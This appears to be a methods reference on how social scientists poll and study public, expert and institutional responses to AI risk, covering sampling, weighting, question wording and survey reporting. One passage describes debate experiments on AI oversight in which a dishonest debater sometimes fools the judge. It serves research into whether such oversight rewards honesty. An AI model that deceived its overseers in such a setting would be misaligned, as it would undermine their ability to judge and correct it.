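# Social science methods for studying how people and institutions respond to advanced AI

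## Which questions social science can answer about AI risk, and with which method

Social scientists who work on AI risk study how people and institutions understand the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and what they do about them. The dangers range from fraud and job losses to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers use the ordinary methods of political science, psychology, sociology and economics. These methods cannot settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. If a quarter of voters expect extinction, that may greatly affect what a legislature does next, but it is very weak evidence about whether extinction will happen.

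Most studies address one of three questions: how many people worry about AI, why they worry, and what they or the organisations they work for do about it. To estimate how many people worry, researchers need a sample that represents the whole population, which a few dozen volunteers can't provide. To learn why, they need people's own explanations or an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. To find out what people and organisations do, they need records such as votes, donations, budgets and minutes, because people don't report their own behaviour reliably.

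### Groups and methods

Researchers put these questions to the public, AI experts and decision-makers. The experts are mostly people who build or study AI systems. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. The decision-makers are executives, legislators and officials, including those who run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The case for studying them comes from safety engineering. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from earlier disasters with complex technology, argues that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around a model. If that is right, tests of the model alone miss much of the risk.

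A poll puts the same questions to a sample of a population, ideally a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. An expert survey does the same with people who work on AI. In a forecasting exercise, experts or practised forecasters give numerical probabilities for defined events. A semi-structured interview has a fixed list of topics but leaves the interviewer free to follow up on answers. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign treatments at random, so that the groups differ only by treatment and luck. A field study follows what people do in real workplaces or around real events. A case study uses an organisation's documents and the accounts of people who took part to reconstruct how it reached a decision. In a simulation exercise, participants act out a situation that has not happened yet. AI models can help with several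 of these methods, and Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, therefore treats AI as both a tool and an object of social science.

| Question | Group | Method | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people worry about AI? | Public | Poll | Why they worry |
| What do the people who build AI expect? | Experts | Expert survey, forecasting exercise | Whether they are right |
| Why does someone worry, or not? | Any | Semi-structured interview | How common the reason is |
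| Does an argument change minds? | Mostly the public | Randomised experiment | Whether the effect survives outside the study |
| What did people do after a real event? | Public, workers | Field study | Whether the event was the cause |
| How did a company or government decide? | Decision-makers | Case study | Whether others decide the same way |
| How might officials act in a crisis without precedent? | Decision-makers | Simulation exercise | Whether they would do so in earnest |

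### Measuring one worry

Suppose a researcher wants to know how common it is for people in the United States to be concerned that AI threatens human survival. That concern is the construct, which is what the researcher wants to measure, as distinct from the question used to measure it. Different questions about the same construct will not all produce the same number. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported on a related question and found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race. YouGov's question is literally broader, since AI is a technology, but its figure is 32 points lower. "Will cause the end" is harder to agree to than "potential threat". The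 two pollsters also reach people in different ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

A survey's sample is the people who answered, and its population is everyone the conclusion is about. A sample misleads when it includes too many people from a group whose answers differ from the rest. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives are now concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. In a population split evenly between these two groups, the true figure would be 52.5%, but a sample that is 70% liberal would give 55.9%. In 2023, when YouGov found 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives, the same sample would have given 42.9% instead of 43.5%, an error too small to matter much. A recruiting method that caused little error three years ago can therefore cause a larger one now, because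 opinion has since split along ideological lines.

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 52, 51, 50 and 52% from 2023 to 2026. These steady totals do not prove that individuals give steady answers, because the totals would be the same if a tenth of the respondents changed sides each year and the changes cancelled out. To find out, a researcher has to ask the same people again after a few weeks. The equivalent check in interview studies is whether two people, working separately, sort the same passage into the same category.

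Validity is the extent to which a question captures the construct. Pew's question may be highly reliable and still have poor validity for the example here, because a person can be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life on account of their job, their children's homework or their electricity bill. Repeating the question will never reveal this, but asking about the same thing in several ways can. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one, though the percentages varied. Where pollsters offer a middle answer, many people choose it (37% did in Pew's latest survey) and the share with a positive view shrinks to 9%. A report can therefore safely say that Americans lean negative about AI in general without quoting a survey question, but it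 should always give the question alongside a percentage.

Another test is to include an item that nobody should endorse. In *How social science research can inform AI governance*, a talk from the COVID years, Baobao Zhang described a survey of 2,000 Americans that she and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018. Each respondent rated five challenges drawn at random from a list of 13, such as data privacy and AI-enhanced cyberattacks. On average, the public considered all 13 important. An audience member asked whether the list had included an invented challenge to identify people who call everything important. It had not, and Zhang thought it was a good idea for the next round. Without such an item, researchers can't tell how much of the result reflects politeness rather than concern.

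External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. In research on attitudes to AI, the obvious threat to it is change over time. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, so even a flawless study from that December was out of date within eight months. Results may also differ between places. Zhang wanted to put the same questions to people in the United States, the European Union and China at about the same time, because answers shift with framing, and comparing separately worded national polls would confuse differences in wording with differences between countries.

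### Concern, probability, priority and behaviour

Much confusion about public opinion on AI comes from treating four constructs as one: concern that AI threatens human survival, belief that extinction is likely, ranking the issue high among political priorities, and taking action on it. None of these implies the next. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may reasonably be very concerned, because everyone's life is at stake. A person may also think extinction is likely but give higher priority to housing costs, because they don't expect extinction for two hundred years.

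Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, so most of the voters who named AI did not call extinction likely and presumably chose it for another reason. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because the question measured how voters ranked AI against other issues, and a voter who can pick only two can leave AI out and still care about it. Voters may also differ in what they mean by "likely", with one using it for a 20% chance and another for 80%.

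People's use of AI is an even poorer guide to their attitudes towards it. Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. According to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, while the share who used it for research rose from 37% to more than half. A researcher who inferred attitudes from usage would have got the trend backwards. The two trends are compatible, because someone can use a chatbot and still fear extinction. Behaviour that reflects that fear would be something like writing to a representative, giving money or changing a vote.

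Few studies measure what people actually do. Even the Social Change Lab's March 2026 randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, discussed in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, measured "willingness to act", which is self-reported. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings have raised public interest in regulation.

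### Two programmes for social science

The use of social science for AI safety has two origins. One is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which sought help with a design problem. One way to align an AI system, that is, to make it reliably do what people want, is to ask people many questions about which actions are better or worse and train the system on their answers. Biased or ignorant answers then produce a badly aligned system. A proposal called debate aims to improve people's judgments by having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. The hope is that honest argument wins, but this depends on the judge. The AI systems of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well, to find out for which tasks and which judges the winning strategy is an honest one.

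Informal trials of debate with human players show how such experiments can go wrong. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge could not see the picture, and each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is hard for a human liar but might not be for an AI. The experiment would then have poor external validity for debates between AIs. In a debate on theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side.

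OpenAI promised full-time jobs for social scientists when it announced the paper, under the same title (2019), and the programme continues elsewhere. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (including Irving) for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. They include biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's own expertise. AI systems can now argue for themselves, so human stand-ins for the debaters matter less than they did and the judges matter more.

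A social scientist who commented under *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a forum thread about the paper, agreed that social scientists are needed but disagreed with most of the paper. The commenter objected that it treats human values as a "species-level" set of decision rules, when anthropologists and sociologists broadly reject the idea of a common ethical core, and that an average across cultures might represent none of them. This is a little unfair to the paper, since Irving and Askell write that values may vary across cultures and that no learned model of them will apply everywhere. But they set groups aside because one person's values are hard enough, and their experiments study how well an individual judges an argument. The commenter is right that this looks more like cognitive science. The later work includes "plural and contested values" as another of the five bottlenecks,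 which is a partial concession to the commenter.

Vael Gates, in *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, made the more practical complaint that people read the 2019 call far too broadly. Gates, a computational cognitive scientist and so the kind of person the call was for, took it to mean a handful of experimentalists with doctorates and programming skills, and guessed that zero to two such jobs opened each year. Gates considered surveys of and interviews with AI researchers a separate path, "meta-research", with perhaps five to 20 excellent people on it and room for few more. These are one job-seeker's estimates. Gates's favourite criticism of the post was that it confused the number of funded jobs with the amount of work that needs doing, and a commenter who had advised the UK government on AI safety found the sociologists on the teams involved "massively useful". Gates also remarked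 that surveys help most when the people running them already know what they will do with the answers.

Zhang's programme is the other line of research, and its results are meant for different users. She argued that the people AI will affect deserve a hearing, and that public opinion, which has shaped policy on climate change and immigration, may well shape AI policy too. Her 2018 survey found that Americans overwhelmingly wanted AI to be carefully managed but had low to moderate trust in the organisations that would have to manage it. For other questions she pointed to interviews with elites and to ethnography, in which the researcher spends long periods among the people under study. She also endorsed Irving and Askell's paper. The two programmes are compatible, but they differ in whether researchers may select or train the people they study. Irving and Askell describe their goal as engineering,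 so they can train a poor judge or drop one. A pollster who dropped everyone who reasoned badly would no longer be describing the public. The methods in the rest of this reference belong to Zhang's programme, so researchers using them have to take people and institutions as they are.

Sloane and Moss (2019), in *AI's social sciences deficit*, argue that quantitative methods alone are not enough and urge AI engineers to draw on the whole range of social science, including qualitative work. They call it misguided to frame social issues only in ways that suit "abstract lab situations or thought experiments" (quoted in Experientia's post of the same title). Qualitative work is surely needed to learn why people worry or how a company persuades itself to go ahead with a release, but learning how many people worry requires counting. Lazar and Nelson (2023) later made a similar argument about AI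 safety as a whole, calling its technical agenda inadequate without a sociotechnical approach, one that studies the technology together with the society around it. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) turned that approach into a set of research proposals.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Across disciplines, researchers studied people less often than the value they placed on such studies would suggest, and they named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, ahead of money. One interviewee had given up a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Respondents also rated how useful human and non-human methods are for studying four risks, including human extinction. Sociotechnical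 researchers preferred human methods by an estimated 0.74 scale points. The preference was 0.33 points weaker for future harms and 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and they acknowledge that interview volunteers were probably already engaged with human research. The same may be true of survey respondents, in which case the field is less interested in such work than these answers suggest.

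## Polling the public about AI risk

Measuring how many people worry about AI risk takes five steps. A pollster decides which population the result should describe, draws a sample from it, writes and tests the questions, weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population, and reports the result in enough detail for others to check it. Errors can enter at every step. In the better American polls on AI, though, chance variation in the sample moves a result by two to four percentage points, while changing the question can move it by thirty.

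### Whom to ask

American adults, registered voters and likely voters are different populations, though headlines tend to call them all "Americans". Which group a poll samples often makes little difference to the results. When Demand Progress (2025), a campaign group, asked whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, 76% of adults and 79% of registered voters said yes. Likely voters are harder to define because nobody knows before an election who will vote, so ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) gave every registered voter in their October poll a probability of voting. A researcher should poll voters to estimate the pressure legislators will feel, but it is better to poll all adults, including those who can't vote or never do, to learn what the public would tolerate.

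The pollster then needs a sampling frame, the list from which to select people to invite. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. Pew, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos use standing online panels. People can't volunteer for these panels, which, as Roser explains, recruit at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. An online panel would miss people without internet access, so Pew used to give such members tablets and data plans, and now interviews some people by telephone.

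Random selection determines only who is invited to take a poll. If the people who accept differ from those who don't on the matter being studied, the result has non-response bias. In a poll on AI, people who care about AI may be more likely to take part. A standing panel limits this bias because people join before they know that any particular survey will be about AI, though they can still skip a survey once they see its subject. Analysts can calculate the largest error that non-response could cause, which matters most for the surveys of AI researchers covered in the next section.

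### Opt-in panels

Opt-in panels, whose members volunteered to join and are usually paid, are cheaper and faster. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters through such panels in two days.

Opt-in polls can overstate how many people hold rare views. In December 2023, *The Economist* published a poll by YouGov, which draws its samples from an opt-in panel. It found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. For *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), Pew Research Center asked five of the poll's questions, with the same wording and format, to 5,140 members of its randomly recruited panel. Only 3% of under-30s agreed with the statement, the same share as in every other age group. Pew blames "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward and may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening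 questions. In a 2022 opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of under-30s and 24% of respondents who identified as Hispanic said they were licensed to operate a certain class of nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero.

Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, a poll will put an opinion that 3% of people hold at 7.7%, more than double the true figure, but one that 52% hold at 51.8%. So an opt-in poll may be good enough to show that half the public worries about AI, but useless for estimating how many people would welcome human extinction or have joined a protest outside an AI company. AI programs that fill in online surveys (covered in a later section) add to the problem.

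Roser left all opt-in polls out of his comparison. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, thinks that rejecting opt-in polls in general goes too far. They came closer to the result of the 2020 presidential election than probability polls did, and YouGov is one of the better firms that use them. He thinks the problems with opt-in polls vary by topic and subgroup, and he distrusts their findings about small groups, such as young people, on controversial subjects.

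One finding about young people in the AI Policy Institute's poll deserves this distrust. The share of voters more concerned than excited about AI rises from 41% at ages 18 to 34 to 73% at 65 and over, which the institute calls the widest demographic split in its study. Probability polls do not show this pattern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey, nearly equal shares of the youngest generation (78%) and baby boomers (82%) were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, against 39% of all adults. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% of under-30s and 30% of those 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. The questions differ, and the institute polled likely voters rather than all adults, so these comparisons do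 not prove that the young panel members answered carelessly. But random clicking spreads a group's answers evenly over the options, and the youngest voters' answers in the institute's poll were spread more evenly than any other age group's (26% excited, 33% neutral or unsure, 41% concerned). The age gap is not a sound basis for planning a campaign until a probability sample has reproduced it.

### Sampling error and weighting

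Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck. The usual measure of that luck is the margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 makes the interval wide enough to contain the true share in 95% of samples. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, because that gives the largest margin. For Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 people, p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/1,397, or 0.000179. The square root of that is 0.0134, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. Quinnipiac published a margin of 3.3 points.

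The difference comes mostly from weighting. If half the adults in a town have a degree but 750 people in a sample of 1,000 do, the pollster can correct the imbalance by counting each person without a degree twice and each graduate as two-thirds of a person. The 250 people without a degree then supply half the result, so chance in who they happen to be matters more. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the variance of the estimate. When unequal weights are the cause, a common approximation is the sample size times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In this example, it is 1.33. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, from 3.1 to 3.6 points.

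Dividing Quinnipiac's published margin of error by the margin for a simple random sample of the same size, then squaring the result, gives a design effect of about 1.6. Its 1,397 interviews are therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 880. The number of interviews alone can be quite misleading. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) had 2,140 interviews and a margin of 2.9 points, while ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos had 2,545 and a margin of 2. By the same calculation, they are as precise as simple random samples of roughly 1,140 and 2,400 people, so the ABC sample is only a fifth larger but about twice as informative.

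Margins of error are larger for subgroups than for the full sample. Annenberg's survey had a design effect of 1.67 and included 157 independents. If the same design effect holds for them, their margin of error is 10 points, and most differences between independents and other respondents in that survey are probably noise.

The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. In October, 49% of adults told ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos that they trusted neither party to handle AI better, while AP-NORC had found 39% two weeks earlier. ABC asked only half its sample, which gave a margin of 2.8 points. Combined with AP-NORC's margin, that makes the margin for the difference 4 points. The actual difference is 10 points, which is too large for chance to explain, and is most likely because the two pollsters asked the question differently.

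Weights can correct only for traits the pollster knows about. Annenberg weights by age, sex, race, education and region, among other things. If people without a degree who answer polls are more comfortable with computers than those who don't answer, counting each respondent twice won't remove that bias. The formula for the margin of error also assumes random selection. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of 4.2 points for its opt-in sample, but nobody knows what chance a given voter had of being in those panels, so this margin can't be interpreted in the same way as Quinnipiac's.

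### Five ways to ask whether AI is good or bad

The five surveys in Roser's comparison each asked for an overall judgement in a different way. The ABC figures come from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

| Pollster and dates | What respondents had to judge | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Whether more use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
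| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Whether AI's impact on the US over ten years will be positive, negative or equal, with "very" and "somewhat" on each side | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, or more good than harm | 55% | None | 34% |
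| ABC News, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society, with degrees up to "extremely" | 57% | None | 42% |

The positive share is 9 to 18% in polls that offered a middle answer and 34 to 42% in polls that didn't. The negative share also rises without a middle answer, but by less. If Gallup and ABC had measured the same opinion in the same people, Gallup's 52% middle group would have split into about 33 points for "good" and 18 for "bad" in ABC's poll, which had no middle answer. By this rough estimate, most people in the middle are mild optimists, and leaving them out of the ratio makes the public look gloomier than it is. The negative side leads by only 1.4 to one in ABC's poll, whereas Roser points out that concern exceeds excitement by more than five to one in Pew's survey.

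The guess is rough, because doing harm is not quite the same as being bad for society and the two surveys were five months apart. A pollster can measure the effect of a middle option with a split ballot, which offers the option to a random half of the sample. Any difference between the halves beyond what chance would explain is then due to the option.

More respondents were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys, but they were a majority in only three. At Gallup and Annenberg they made up 39%. Roser's claim that negative views lead however the question is asked is slightly too strong. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but respondents were tied on its effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. Quinnipiac found a clear negative lead when it asked about day-to-day life, so the evidence on personal effects conflicts. Annenberg asked about 13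 areas of life across two waves, and people expected more harm than benefit in 12 of them, most of all for privacy. The exception was medical research, where 57% expected AI to be good and only 16% expected it to be bad. Overall, Americans lean negative about AI in general and its effect on the country, but not about its effect on medical research.

Testing a survey question on a few people shows how they interpret it. Before running a pilot survey in six countries for *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) had five experts review the questions, discussed them with people from countries where none of the team had lived, and ran two trials with six and five participants. They learned, for instance, that Japanese respondents asked for a "story" about AI might give rumours as well as facts. Such testing takes little effort, yet 38 of the 44 papers they reviewed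 reported none.

### Whether concern means belief

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent of respondents were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser adds the first two figures and concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

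A person who is concerned that AI could threaten human survival presumably thinks the chance is above zero, since it makes little sense to be concerned about something you are sure can't happen. But that is a very weak belief. Nearly everyone who has thought about asteroids believes that one could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's question contained two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and had no answer for people who reject the premise. Somebody who considers the idea science fiction had to choose "not concerned at all", the same answer as somebody who thinks extinction is likely but is not concerned about it. "Somewhat concerned" is also an easy answer to give a live interviewer who asks about the survival of humanity.

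Questions about the size of the risk give a better test. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. In ABC's October poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, and in the poll by *The Argument* described earlier, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. The share falls from 73% to 27% as the claim gets stronger, as one would expect if people had a rough probability in mind and compared it with the wording. Roser's reading therefore holds if "a risk" means a chance worth some worry. Quoting the 73% as the share of Americans who expect AI to endanger humanity overstates that share by a factor of two or more.

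Poll respondents distinguish between the dangers of AI rather than calling them all alarming, and they will say when one doesn't worry them. ABC News reports that the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for extinction, which came last. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 69% of employed people were not concerned that it would make their own jobs obsolete.

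Why they are concerned about human survival is less clear. Quinnipiac also asked in September which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone worried about a terrorist using a chatbot and someone worried about an AI escaping human control can both be "very concerned" about human survival, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people fear loss of control. To measure that, a pollster would have to name the mechanism in the question. To separate belief from concern, the pollster would also have to ask the same respondents how likely they think that outcome is.

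### Slowing, pausing and stopping

If people are really concerned about AI, they should want something done about it. Three pollsters asked about the pace of AI within two weeks of each other in September 2026, shortly after prominent warnings (a later section examines their effect on opinion). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter said at the right pace. Quinnipiac asked which of four courses American AI companies should take, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

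These results point in the same direction, but Quinnipiac's figures add up to 77% for slowing or stopping AI development, 13 points more than the share in AP-NORC's poll who thought it was moving too quickly. Presumably some people who don't object to the current pace still choose caution when a pollster lists it as an option and mentions safety. In Quinnipiac's sample, 38% were very concerned about human survival and 30% wanted to stop development, so at least 8% of all respondents were very concerned but did not choose stopping.

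Support for stopping also depends on which other options respondents are given. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven, about double Quinnipiac's 30%. Opinion may have changed in the year between the two polls, but the public has hardly become less concerned, so the question format is the better explanation. A person who would rather slow down than stop can still say yes to a pause when it is the only proposal. Future of Life Institute also found nearly three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents must have supported both. A question about one proposal measures how many people could accept it, while a choice among several measures how many prefer it. Both are worth knowing, but a report should never present the share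 who could accept a proposal as the share who prefer it.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that offered only two options, each with a reason attached. Eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who wanted to stop altogether, or who thought the current speed was fine, had to pick one of the two, which makes it hard to tell whether support for caution was really stronger here than in other polls.

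Question wording also affects how partisan the issue looks. The AI Policy Institute calls differences between the parties negligible, since 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The gaps are wider on questions about how serious the problem is. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Republicans who don't think the danger is great can still want an off switch, because the question mentions no drawbacks to having one.

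### Answers that the questionnaire creates

Some respondents have no opinion until a pollster asks for one, and then make up an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 19% said they knew hardly anything about AI, yet only 4% of that group failed to say how concerned they were. Their concern may be real, since people can fear what they don't understand, but it probably rests on little knowledge and could change with the next question. Pollsters find more uncertainty when they offer it as an answer. In Annenberg's polling, 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 30% were not sure how AI would affect competition with China.

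Annenberg ran the reliability check described earlier, interviewing 1,241 people in the spring and again about four months later. Their two answers on AI's expected impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. So most people are not making up their answers on the spot, though many individual answers changed while the overall results stayed stable. The correlation also slightly overstates how consistent people were, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241, presumably leaving out those who were unsure at least once.

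People who have no opinion, or who find a statement confusing, tend to agree with it. Pew gives this bias as one reason it would not have used an agree/disagree format for the Holocaust question. The three highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's report all come from agree/disagree statements: 86% for the off switch, 84% for a statement on the risk of losing control, and 82% for the view that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control over it. A pollster can measure the bias by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If 82% agreed with the original and 35% with its opposite, at least 17% would agree with whichever of the two they were given. The statement on losing control has a second fault. It combines the claim that the risk is serious with the claim that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, so a voter who accepts only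 the first claim cannot answer accurately.

Earlier questions affect answers to later ones. Someone who has just answered questions about hacking and job losses will probably approach a question about extinction in a darker mood than someone who has just considered new cancer drugs. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos opened their October questionnaire with questions about the midterm elections, which may have encouraged people to answer later questions as Democrats or Republicans. They also shuffled the issues on their list, and Pew reverses the first two answer options for some respondents. Shuffling spreads an order effect evenly over the items but does not remove it. Tahaei and colleagues moved the questions about respondents' backgrounds towards the end of their pilot so that people would not answer with a stereotype of their own group in mind.

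Sponsors can usually influence a poll's results through their choice of questions, without falsifying anything. The AI Policy Institute, which has its own policy position, concludes in its report that voters want binding safety rules. When it asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% the standards. A campaigner could truthfully quote either 63% or 21% as support for a ban. The institute sensibly interprets the larger figure more as opposition to having no rules than as a desire for a ban. But its wording strongly favored the standards, its preferred option. The standards included preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity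 with users, so it is not surprising that only 8% chose no regulation over standards.

The institute published the wording of every question and reported that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking, which few sponsors volunteer. It also had YouGov repeat some of the questions in 2023 and got similar results. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and both polls could share the same errors.

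When a poll's sponsor has a stake in the result, readers have reason to check the question's wording but not to dismiss the answer. Demand Progress, a campaign group, found 76% support for proving safety before release, in a question that mentioned no downside. Quinnipiac, which is non-partisan, found 86% support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Demand Progress's figure was lower perhaps because its poll offered "unsure" as an answer, which 12% chose. Companies also commission polls. Tahaei and colleagues note that Google promoted public optimism about AI with a survey it ran with Ipsos, while other Ipsos surveys showed growing nervousness.

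### Concern and political priority

Most published polling on AI as a political issue consists of ratings, in which respondents score each item separately and don't have to choose between them. In the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Such ratings help rank the aims of AI policy, but they can't show whether people care more about AI than about rent.

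To measure how important AI is to voters compared with other issues, a poll has to make them choose, as the poll by *The Argument* did when 6% put AI in their top two. The result depends on which issues the pollster lists and how finely it divides them. If the list has separate entries for prices, jobs and the economy, for example, it splits economic worry three ways and makes AI look more important by comparison. Asking voters to name the most important problem in their own words avoids this, but the pollster then has to sort the answers. The AI Policy Institute reports that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but voters can predict this while caring about something else themselves.

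AI may rank low among voters' priorities partly because many people trust neither party on it. When an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked which party people trusted on 13 issues, 49% trusted neither on AI, the highest share for any issue, ahead of corruption at 41%. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to base their vote on it, however worried they are.

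People may oppose local data centres for reasons other than fear of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Asked for their reasons, 72% of the opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac read out only those three reasons, so the poll cannot show how many opponents were motivated by fear of AI. Annenberg's repeated interviews suggest that opposition to data centres and fear of AI can change independently. Between its spring and summer waves, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 17. The share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 2 points, well within sampling error.

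### Reporting, and the case against surveys

A reader can check a poll only if the pollster publishes the exact questions and answer options, their order, the dates, the population, how people were recruited and interviewed, the weights, the design effect and who paid for the poll. The pollster should also note every change to a question it asks repeatedly. In 2021, Pew prefaced its question on excitement and concern with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". It later dropped both but still reports the results as one trend, with a footnote that lets a cautious reader start the series in 2022.

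Academic surveys on AI often fall short of this. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not disclose their funding, 10 did not report where they recruited participants and 35 did not report whether they paid them. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used the term differently, and Tahaei and colleagues describe an "illusion of representation". Their review covered conference and journal papers and excluded pollsters such as Pew and Gallup, so these counts don't describe the surveys in the table above. Pollsters can address the criticism about disclosure by publishing more details of their surveys.

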